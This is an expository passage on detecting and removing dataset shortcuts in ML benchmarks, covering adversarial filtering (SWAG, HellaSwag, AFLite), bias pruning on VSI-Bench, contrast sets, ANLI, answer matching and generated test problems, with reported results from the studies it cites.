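Editing works only for cues that someone has already identified. To test for unknown ones, researchers often give a trained model a different dataset for the same task, hoping the old shortcuts won't work there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) checked whether this works for models that find answers in a passage of text, all trained on the popular dataset SQuAD.

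They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those that a shortcut can solve and those that it can't, and computed how much lower accuracy was on the second group. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

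Rankings from three of the datasets agreed fairly well with the one based on shortcuts, with τ of about 0.75 or more. But τ was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, lower than the 0.70 for SQuAD's ordinary validation set, which isn't shifted. The top model on Natural Questions could therefore rely on shortcuts more than the top model on SQuAD's validation set.

One reason is that different datasets share the same shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and measured how much accuracy it lost on SQuAD questions where the shortcuts fail. The average loss was about 3% after training on SQuAD, but 15% after TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though, because TriviaQA was also the best of the five at identifying models that rely on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual format of the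 passages in SearchQA and Natural Questions affects the scores on those two datasets.

A poor score on a shifted test is also ambiguous, because the new questions may be harder or look unfamiliar. A designer can at least check whether the shift removes the shortcut by training a partial-input probe on the old dataset and scoring it on the new one. If the probe still does well, a full model could do well by using the same shortcut, so its good score would be weak evidence of the intended skill.

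## Filtering out the questions that probes can answer

A designer who has a bias score for every question can delete the questions with the highest scores or replace their wrong answer options. Both are forms of adversarial filtering, which can remove real shortcuts. But how well it works depends on the probe, and a filtered benchmark can look cleaner and harder than it is.

### Replacing the wrong answers

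Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build the SWAG benchmark. Each question describes a moment in a video and offers four endings, and the right one comes from the video's next caption. People who write wrong answers leave artifacts, as SNLI's workers did, so the researchers had a language model generate 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question and used classifiers to choose among them.

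The researchers split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones. The classifier combined four simple models of style, which used features such as length and word choice. In each test question, the researchers removed two wrong endings that the classifier had easily identified and added candidates that it scored as more likely to be real. As they repeated this with new splits, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Finally, paid workers checked the endings, and the researchers dropped any generated ones that the workers called gibberish or preferred to the real one.

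At release, the best model scored 59% and people scored 88%. But a model given only the endings already scored about 43%, above the 25% expected by chance. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artifacts probably remained, since their classifiers had used only stylistic features.

BERT soon scored over 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how. BERT needed only 64 training questions to beat the previous best model. When they trained and tested it on the endings alone, its score fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still scored 60.4%. BERT could therefore answer most questions without the scene or the word order, apparently by recognising which words a person would use.

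A stronger filter alone would not have prevented this. Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT itself as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because even the most convincing endings differed from human writing in ways it could detect. On endings from GPT, a better language model, its accuracy fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given, so the quality of the generator limits what filtering can achieve.

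Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag to replace SWAG, using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. They also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The best model scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. They estimated by extrapolation that matching people would take a billion hours of training on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms improved. By 2025, the small probe that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 87% from the endings alone.

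Human checks can also undo part of the filtering. A classifier used to pick convincing wrong endings will sometimes pick one that is a good continuation. On HellaSwag's video captions, people initially agreed with the official answer only 60% of the time. Replacing the endings that workers found realistic raised this to 94% but also made the questions easier for BERT.

### AFLite step by step

SWAG's method needs a large supply of spare wrong answers, which most benchmarks don't have. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes whole items instead. As Le Bras and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works as follows, with their settings for SNLI:

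1. Train a language model on a random 10% of the dataset, then set that part aside. Use the model to convert every other item into a list of numbers, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Pick 50,000 of the remaining items at random, train a linear classifier on their numbers, and have it predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
3. Compute each item's predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among those made when the item was outside the training set.
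4. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75, or until the dataset has shrunk to a size chosen in advance.

Fixing the numbers in the first step saves a great deal of computation, because only the small linear classifiers need retraining.

A toy dataset of eight sentence pairs shows how this works. Half of the hypotheses contain a negation, and those pairs are usually labeled contradiction. To keep the arithmetic short, each classifier trains on all but one item. It predicts the most common label among the training items that match the held-out item on negation, flipping a coin to break ties. The algorithm removes up to two items per round.

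| Item | Negation | Label | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | contradiction | 1 | removed |
| B | yes | contradiction | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | yes | contradiction | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | yes | entailment | 0 | 0 |
| E | no | entailment | 1 | removed |
| F | no | entailment | 1 | 0.5 |
| G | no | entailment | 1 | 0.5 |
| H | no | contradiction | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, the other negated items for item A are two contradictions and one entailment, so its classifier correctly predicts contradiction. Six items tie for the highest score. Suppose the algorithm removes A and E. In the second round, the other negated items for item B are one contradiction and one entailment, so its classifier does no better than chance. No item now reaches 0.75, so the algorithm stops.

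The rule "negation means contradiction, no negation means entailment" was right on six of the eight items and is still right on four of the remaining six, so the shortcut is weaker but not gone. Removing all six high-scoring items at once would have been worse, because only D and H would remain, and the opposite rule would get both right. AFLite therefore removes items in slices and recomputes the scores after each slice. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the dataset left by the full procedure and 72.1% on a dataset of the same size left by a single pass with one model.

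AFLite also worked well on the artificial points in concentric circles, where Le Bras and colleagues knew which features were misleading. In the version with the largest gap between the two classes, the misleading features no longer helped much after filtering, and a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%. The intended rule still worked, and the accuracy of a classifier with a curved boundary fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

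### What AFLite did to SNLI and WinoGrande

To make a harder version of SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, and they filtered the evaluation pairs too. They compared training on the filtered set with training on a random subset of the same size.

| Who answers | All of SNLI | Random 92,000 pairs | Filtered 92,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
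| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. The rest came from removing predictable pairs. Accuracy from the hypothesis alone also fell by over 20 points, to 48.5%, so the filter weakened the artifacts in the hypotheses. It is hard to judge how much of an artifact remains, because the filtered set contains many more neutral pairs than contradictions, and always answering "neutral" may score well above one third.

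However, seeing the caption helped RoBERTa less after filtering. It raised the score by 17.9 points with 92,000 random pairs, but by 14.1 points on the filtered set. A filter that removed only shortcuts should have widened this gap. AFLite's classifiers use features of the whole pair, so they also flag pairs that a model can easily solve by comparing the two sentences. In one deleted pair, the caption describes a little girl with a hat and the hypothesis is "The girl is wearing a hat." Le Bras and colleagues concede that the method may remove examples that are genuinely easy.

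They also used AFLite to produce better training data. This time they filtered less heavily, keeping 182,000 pairs, and tested the trained models on other datasets. One was HANS, whose hypotheses reuse words from the premise without following from it. On the three parts of HANS, RoBERTa scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% after training on the filtered pairs. It scored 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI, and 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8% after training on 182,000 random pairs. On the other two groups of tests, the model trained on the filtered pairs scored within three points of the one trained on all of SNLI. The filtered pairs improved RoBERTa's HANS scores with only a third of the data, which is good evidence that the deleted pairs had taught it shortcuts.

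AFLite was first used to build *WinoGrande* (2019), a benchmark of about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank and two candidate words. An example of this kind of problem is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large." The answer is "trophy", but it becomes "suitcase" if "large" is changed to "small". Writers produced such sentences in pairs, called twins, so most words in a sentence appear equally often with either answer. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), AFLite then discarded problems that more than 75% of the linear classifiers solved, and 12,282 remained.

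The filter often deleted only one twin from a pair, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that slightly more than half of the remaining problems have no twin. Filtering removed patterns that the classifiers could find, but it also disrupted a balance that the writers had deliberately created. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that a model scored 79.1% when WinoGrande came out, compared with 94% for people. By 2022, the leading system had reached 91.2%.

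### Pruning with a probe that can't see the video

Iterative Bias Pruning, from Brown and colleagues, follows the same loop as AFLite but uses a probe that never receives the images or video. Each round removes the questions with the highest bias scores and reruns the audit on the rest. Pruning stops after removing a set number of questions or once no remaining score exceeds a threshold. A question that is easy only for someone who watches the video should get a low bias score and stay in the benchmark.

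Brown and colleagues used a more manual process to make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the cleaned benchmark they released. They wrote separate filters for each type of question, based on statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, or 54%.

They tested the result with their fine-tuned copy of LLaVA-Video-7B. Its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The aim is to lower the score without the video, but deleting questions with guessable answers almost inevitably does that, so the gap between the two scores is a better check on whether the remaining questions depend more on the video. The next table shows this gap after several kinds of pruning and after removing the same share of questions at random.

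| Method | Questions removed | Gap | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, separately for each question type | 54.0% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, separately for each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |

Random removal left the gap at 12.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 over ten tries, so the 16.7 from the hand-written filters is very unlikely to be luck. The automated method achieved about half of that improvement when it ranked questions within each type. When it ranked them only within each answer format, multiple-choice or numerical, and removed fewer of them, it did about as well as random removal.

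In that last case, the average bias score of the remaining questions fell steadily as pruning went on. Deleting the highest scores from any list lowers its average, so the fall alone doesn't show progress. A designer therefore needs to judge a filter with a different model from the one used for filtering, and to compare its results with those of random removal.

The effect also varied between models. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, and by 4.3 for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B. For five other models, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points. Cambrian-S and the fine-tuned model also had the highest blind scores before filtering, so they had presumably gained the most from shortcuts.

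Filtering also changed what VSI-Bench tests. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, which raised the easy questions' share of all relative-direction questions from 22% to 55%. A model that does well on the easy questions could score higher after filtering without having improved. Brown and colleagues therefore present VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test, whose scores shouldn't be compared directly with those on VSI-Bench.

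They did not rerun their audit on the reduced set, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers. For example, if a filter removes objects whose size is close to the average for their category, a model could learn that the average is rarely right.

MMMU served as a negative control, because training on its text had revealed few regularities to remove. Brown and colleagues ranked its 847 multiple-choice questions by how much training had helped the probe, and deleted the top 100. The gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 removals of 100 random questions, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so chance could explain the increase.

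That result is expected if MMMU has few learnable shortcuts, but it only weakly supports the method, because the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, where the filters had removed many shortcuts. A model that had learned MMMU's patterns, if there are any, would have been a better test.

### Filtering by prompting

Many designers filter with existing models instead of training a probe. MMStar excluded questions that language models answered correctly without the image, and then reviewed the rest by hand. MMMU-Pro started by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer.

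Trained probes still did better than chance on both benchmarks, as described earlier. For MMMU-Pro, this may be partly because a filter run on MMMU's questions can't detect artifacts in options added later. Audits should therefore use the final version of a benchmark.

GoldenSwag shows the limits of prompting more clearly. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found nonsensical text in HellaSwag, as well as questions that a model could answer without the context. The paper presents a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which prompting without the context works less well. Yet the trained probe of Chandak and colleagues scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. After correcting for chance, the share of questions that the endings give away rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

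The cleaning removed questions that an untrained model could guess, but it left the difference in style between human and machine-written endings, which a trained model can learn. It may even have made that difference easier to detect. If it removed questions in which the human-written ending was also garbled, the remaining right answers would stand out more. GoldenSwag may still be a better test of common sense in other ways, since nonsensical questions are bad for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

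*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses seven open models to shrink existing benchmarks. The method removes a random 90% of the questions that all seven models answer correctly with confidence above 0.8, and keeps the rest so that later models still face some easy questions. It also removes questions that all seven answer correctly, with the same confidence, when shown only the answer options, and it thins out groups of near-duplicates.

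Removing the questions that probes could answer shortened ARC by 69%, MMLU by 43% and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by 34%. The ranking of 29 models hardly changed, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.95 on each benchmark. On ARC, filtering also raised the scores' correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, from 0.783 to 0.845. A random subset of the same size had a correlation of 0.774. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation changed by about 0.01 or less.

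These results support the filter as a way to save computation, but it removes few shortcuts. Only 4.4% of MMLU's questions met the condition for the options alone, and none of CommonsenseQA's did, yet the trained probe's score on MMLU was equivalent to 19% of the questions being given away. Gupta and colleagues chose a strict rule because they treat success without the question as a sign of contamination and wanted few false alarms. A model might also succeed through an artifact or by guessing the missing question, and the rule doesn't distinguish between these causes.

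### A penalty for the model used as the filter

Filtering removes questions that are easy for one particular model, so it can make a benchmark unfair to that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They filtered the evaluation questions using AFLite with features from each model in turn, then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models.

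Stronger filters generally made the test harder for all models. But models other than the weakest usually fell several places in the ranking when the filter was built from the same base model as they were, and no model rose. The rest of the ranking was also unstable. Before filtering, most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%. With scores so close together, a few lucky answers can change a model's rank.

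In an apparent exception, BERT-Large got the highest score on HellaSwag even though it was the filter. It was the strongest model in that comparison, so filtering may have reduced its lead without eliminating it. The later human checks also made the questions easier for it again.

A designer could combine several different models in the filter, as Phang and colleagues suggest, to spread the penalty among them. It also makes sense to leave the filter models and closely related models out of any published ranking, or at least to mark their scores. Neither step helps if the surviving questions are so hard that every model scores close to chance.

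### Wrong labels survive

A question with the wrong official answer is very likely to remain after filtering, because a probe that answers it correctly is marked wrong and the question looks difficult. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions are mislabeled, and the filter removes 60% of the correctly labeled questions but none of the mislabeled ones. The filtered benchmark then has 388 correctly labeled questions and 30 mislabeled ones, so the share of mislabeled questions rises from 3% to 7.2%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can have this effect, and say that their attempt to detect wrong labels did not work well.

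Five workers labeled each evaluation pair in SNLI and MultiNLI, so we can look for this problem there. Phang and colleagues found that workers' agreement was consistently high on the pairs AFLite removed in its first round. Agreement was lower on the pairs that survived filtering, and it fell further as the filter model got stronger. Using several models as filters would not solve this, since it happened with all kinds of models.

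Low agreement on a pair may mean that its label is wrong, that the pair is ambiguous, or that it is hard enough for careless workers to make mistakes. In each case, marking a model's answer right or wrong becomes less meaningful, and scores on a filtered benchmark depend heavily on such pairs. Human accuracy drops from 88.1% to 77.8% when SNLI is filtered, which fits this explanation. A designer can have people relabel the questions that survive filtering, which costs less than checking the whole dataset, or score models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

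### Why scores rise quickly after filtering

Deleting the questions that a strong model answers correctly also makes later progress look faster than it is. Goel describes a designer who tests a leading model and keeps only the 30% of questions it gets wrong, so that model scores 0% when the benchmark launches. A second model that is equally good but makes its mistakes independently will score 70%, even though it is no better than the first.

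Goel points out that real models' errors are correlated, which makes the jump smaller. Suppose 20% of the original questions are too hard for any current model, and a model answers each of the others correctly with probability 7/8. Its overall score is then 70%. The filter keeps all the hard questions and the one in eight of the others that the model happened to miss, which make up another 10% of the original set. A second model of the same ability will get 7/8 of that 10% right, so it will score about 29% on the filtered benchmark, where the first model scores 0%.

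Whether a question survives the filter depends on luck as well as difficulty. Running the filter model several times and removing only the questions it answers reliably would not fix this, because it would leave even more questions that the model sometimes gets right. It is better to estimate the starting score by rerunning the model on the surviving questions or by testing a comparable model that played no part in the selection.

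Goel advises working out how the surviving questions differ from the deleted ones, because progress on the benchmark will mostly be progress on that difference. If the deleted questions had guessable answers and the surviving ones require watching the video, that is the difference the designer wanted. But if the surviving questions have ambiguous wording or wrong labels, better scores will mean little.

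## Writing questions that resist shortcuts

Filtering can only choose among existing questions. A designer who can still change how people write or answer the questions can pair each one with a near-copy that has a different answer, ask writers for questions that a model gets wrong, remove the answer options, or generate new questions for every test. Each design blocks some shortcuts and leaves others open, so the new benchmark needs its own audit.

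### Two images for one question

In the original VQA dataset, the answer is "yes" for 98% of the questions that start with "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that start with "Is the man standing". To build VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues showed a worker 24 photographs similar to the original for each question and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph.

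Four made-up items show what this does to a blind probe:

| Item | Question | Photograph | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the man standing? | a man at a bus stop | yes |
| 2 | Is the man standing? | a man on a bench | no |
| 3 | Is there a clock? | a station hall | yes |
| 4 | Is there a clock? | a garden | no |

A probe given only the text receives the same input for items 1 and 2, so it gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right. The same is true of items 3 and 4, so the probe scores 50% whatever it has learned. Its average bias score is also 0.5. For example, if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the clock question, it scores 0.9 on item 3 and 0.1 on item 4. If a model earns a point only for getting both items in a pair right, the probe scores zero.

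This guarantee depends on complete pairs. If nobody finds a photograph for item 4, a probe that has learned the old patterns gets items 2 and 3 right and scores 67%. In VQA v2, workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, in some cases because the question was about something that rarely varies, such as the color of a banana. About 9% of the new photographs had the same most common answer as the old ones. For every 100 original questions there are therefore about 178 items, and a perfect blind probe could get about 107 of them right, or 60%.

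Goyal and colleagues' question-only network scored 43.0% on the new dataset, down from 48.2% on the old one. The best full model fell less, from 60.4% to 59.1%, so its lead over the question-only network grew from 12.2 points to 16.1. Part of that growth came from a training set twice as large. With training sets of about equal size, the lead was 14.6 points.

Pairing images blocks only shortcuts that use the question alone. Dancette and colleagues found a rule in VQA v2 that also uses the image, answering "tennis" when the photograph contains a racket. After pairing, a designer should rerun the text-only probe, then run it again with a list of the objects in the image added to its input. Both items in a pair must stay in the same cross-validation fold. Otherwise, a probe trained on item 3 could learn that a repeated question has the opposite answer and use that to answer item 4.

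### Contrast sets

Researchers can also pair items by hand in a finished test set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts, usually the dataset's creators, to edit test items slightly, in ways that usually change the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. For example, one sentence says that an astronaut followed a normal career "once she was picked". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. The experts did not look at a model's answers while editing, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses.

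Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them took roughly a week of work. Gardner and colleagues made these edits for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. They also measured *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every version right. They tested people on four of the datasets too.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
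|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The largest drop was 25.7 points, on the reading test DROP. On IMDb, people did about equally well on both versions, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the model's 9.6-point drop. They may explain part of the drop on Quoref, where people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. Consistency also falls as a set gets larger, so consistency figures for different datasets aren't directly comparable. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions gets every item right 25% of the time in a set of two, but only about 6% of the time in a set of four.

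Accuracy can hide a specific weakness. One sentence in the parsing test reads "They demanded talks with local US commanders", and the edited version ends "with great urgency". The parser should attach "with" to "talks" in the original and to "demanded" in the edited version. It got both versions right in only 17.3% of the sets, which suggests that it mostly used a default attachment regardless of the rest of the phrase.

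Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model fails near a test item but can't prove that it succeeds, because nobody can write every possible edit. An edit can also introduce a cue of its own. In one IMDb example, the editor turned a negative review positive by making the gags "hilarious" and the premise "perfect", and a word-count classifier might well label the edited review correctly. Such a classifier, given the whole text, is therefore worth rerunning, along with a partial-input baseline scored on consistency. If every edit is in the hidden part and changes the answer, the partial-input baseline must score zero.

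### Writers who try to fool a model

Designers can also ask people to write questions that a current model gets wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues used this method in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) to build ANLI, the inference dataset on which Saxon and colleagues later found that a model could score high without the premise. A worker received a passage and a label and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers checked the hypotheses that the model misclassified. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model on the collected data and started another round.

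Fooling the model became harder over the three rounds, with the share of hypotheses that fooled it and passed the check falling from 18.3% in the first to 8.6% in the third. The test sets contain only such hypotheses, with the three labels equally common, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. Nie and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa on these sets with and without the passage.

| Round | Passage and hypothesis | Hypothesis only, training data includes ANLI | Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI |
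|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 49.7% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 46.3% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 42.8% | 32.2% |

The last column suggests that the writers got rid of the old artifacts. This makes sense, since the model they had to fool was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI and had presumably learned those patterns. But a probe trained on ANLI itself finds new ones. In the second and third rounds, it keeps 83% and 86% of the full model's advantage over chance. The passage adds only 2.6 and 1.6 points, which could be noise on test sets of 1,000 and 1,200 items.

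Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are so hard that leading models can't beat a guess based on the hypothesis alone. That is plausible, particularly for RoBERTa, because the writers in those two rounds were trying to fool RoBERTa models. XLNet, a different model, scored 50.7% and 48.3% on them. Even so, a score of 44% on the third round gave almost no evidence about whether a model could use the passage.

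The platform Dynabench extended this approach to more tasks, with many people trying to fool a reference model. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that finding questions on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Writers stop asking about whatever the reference model does well, so the test no longer covers the whole skill. A new model can also rank first by making different mistakes from the reference model, not fewer, because the questions were chosen to catch only the reference model's mistakes.

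ANLI's results fit the second objection. After training on all three rounds, BERT scored 46.1% on the third, slightly above RoBERTa's 44.4%. On MultiNLI, where nobody had selected questions to fool either model, RoBERTa led by about five points.

The ANLI paper already contained a partial reply. In the later rounds, Nie and colleagues picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. They also suggested using more varied groups of models and collecting a new round whenever models master the old one. Varied groups would spread the disadvantage across more models, but the benchmark would still lack the topics that all of them handle well. Bowman and Dahl themselves see a use for adversarial competitions, combined with an ordinary benchmark. In these competitions, people try to fool each of several systems and the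 organisers compare how hard it was, so every system faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses.

They also want better ordinary data collection and cite OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset whose creators paid writers a bonus for avoiding overused words and constructions. The bonus may have improved the data in other ways, but the tests by Saxon and colleagues showed that it did not remove the shortcuts.

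A randomised experiment gives better evidence of how adversarial writing affects a dataset. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and got the same base pay, but the adversarial groups also earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions.

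Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests and hurt elsewhere. After training on questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa answered 21.9% of the questions in an older adversarial test exactly right, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On ordinary datasets, adversarial training lowered its score from 66.4% to 60.0% on SQuAD and from 47.0% to 37.0% on TriviaQA. One exception was DROP, where adversarial training helped, but its creators had also used a model to reject easy questions.

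The writers had changed what they asked about. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 209 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "who" or "when", compared with 368 of the ordinary ones. BERT was probably good at names and dates, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided them. Models generally did better when trained on a random sample of all the adversarial writers' questions than when trained only on those that had fooled BERT. The study is about training data, so it doesn't directly measure whether adversarial tests rank models badly. But the drop in "who" and "when" questions is the loss of coverage that Bowman and Dahl describe.

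After each round, a designer should train a new partial-input probe on that round's data, because a probe trained on older datasets would have missed ANLI's new artifacts. Grouping the folds by writer also makes sense. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on ANLI overall but 49.7% on questions from writers who had contributed nothing to the training data. That four-point gap is large enough to justify checking whether the model relies on writers' personal habits, although Nie and colleagues call it negligible.

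### Wrong options written by a model

Language models can easily write wrong options, but options-only results from Chandak and colleagues suggest that using them makes a benchmark easier to solve by shortcuts. The equivalent share of questions given away is 0.19 on MMLU and 0.48 on YourBench's machine-written imitation of it, assuming the imitation also has four options per question.

One explanation is that an answer written by a person stands out among wrong answers written by a machine. That fits HellaSwag, and possibly MMLU-Pro, but not YourBench, where a model also wrote the right options. A writer who knows which option is right, whether a person or a model, may phrase it differently, for example with more detail or care. Having one model reword all the options, as Xin did for GooseReason, makes their style more uniform but may preserve such differences in content.

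The pairing idea from VQA v2 is a stronger remedy. One question can ask which gas plants absorb in photosynthesis and another which gas they release, both with the options "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen". Each option is then right once and wrong once, so a probe given only the options gets exactly one of the two questions right. Pairing is difficult for a benchmark like TruthfulQA, whose options are often complete statements that are true or false regardless of the question. In either case, the designer should retrain the options-only probe on the final options and keep questions that share options in the same fold.

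### Removing the options

In *answer matching*, the method that Chandak and colleagues recommend, a model receives only the question, with no options to compare, and answers it in its own words. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference.

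To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, which measures how far two graders agree beyond chance:

π = (A − E)/(1 − E)

A is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and E is the share expected by chance given how often they mark answers correct. If each grader marks half the answers correct and they agree on 90%, E is 0.5 and π is 0.8.

Qwen2.5-7B answered the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. A program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions graded its free-form answers. The table shows how well other methods agreed with those grades, which served as the standard.

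| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In about 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the answer without the options. It may have used artifacts in the options, but it could also have guessed or tested each option in the problem's equation, which takes some mathematical skill. The π of 0.26 is good evidence that multiple choice and free answers measure different abilities, but only weak evidence about shortcuts.

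MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in ordinary language, so people graded the free-form answers of four leading models. Recent matchers, including small ones, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. With the change of format, several openly available models fell in the rankings, including Gemma-3 27B on MMLU-Pro and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA Diamond, while some of OpenAI's GPT models rose. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20 points. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

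Many existing multiple-choice questions don't work without their options, either because they have no answer by themselves ("Which of these is true?") or because they have several good ones. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that two people considered specific enough and that had a single answer. This removed more than half of the questions and shifted the remainder towards science and mathematics, so some of the changes in ranking and score may not apply to the full benchmarks. They also did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or a list of several answers.

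Removing the options doesn't remove patterns in the questions and answers, such as the many "2"s among the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions. After switching formats, a designer should retrain a probe to answer freely without the image or passage. The designer should also test the matcher, for example by giving it responses that name both the right answer and a wrong one and counting how many it accepts.

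### Questions from a generator

A program that writes new problems for every test prevents models from memorising the answers. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses such a program for 44 types of task, from adding up lists of numbers to Sudoku. Each type has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. The program computes the answer to each problem and accepts any valid solution if there are several.

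This seems to stop models from looking up answers. With web search, GPT-5 gained 16 to 17 points on three sets of published mathematics problems but at most 1.5 points on BeyondBench's hard problems.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer trains on the generator's output. They generated 66,000 problems, a third at each level of difficulty, and fine-tuned five models on them. They then tested the models on problems generated from a different random seed, with no overlap. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

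| Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.6% | 89.2% |
| Medium | 30.3% | 68.4% |
| Hard | 16.4% | 28.6% |
| Overall, as reported | 36.1% | 57.4% |

The overall score before training is the average of the scores on the three levels. After training, that average would be 62.1%, but the overall score is given as 57.4%, so the overall gain was either 21 or 26 points, depending on which figures are right. Training on only a fifth of the problems raised the overall score to 48.7%.

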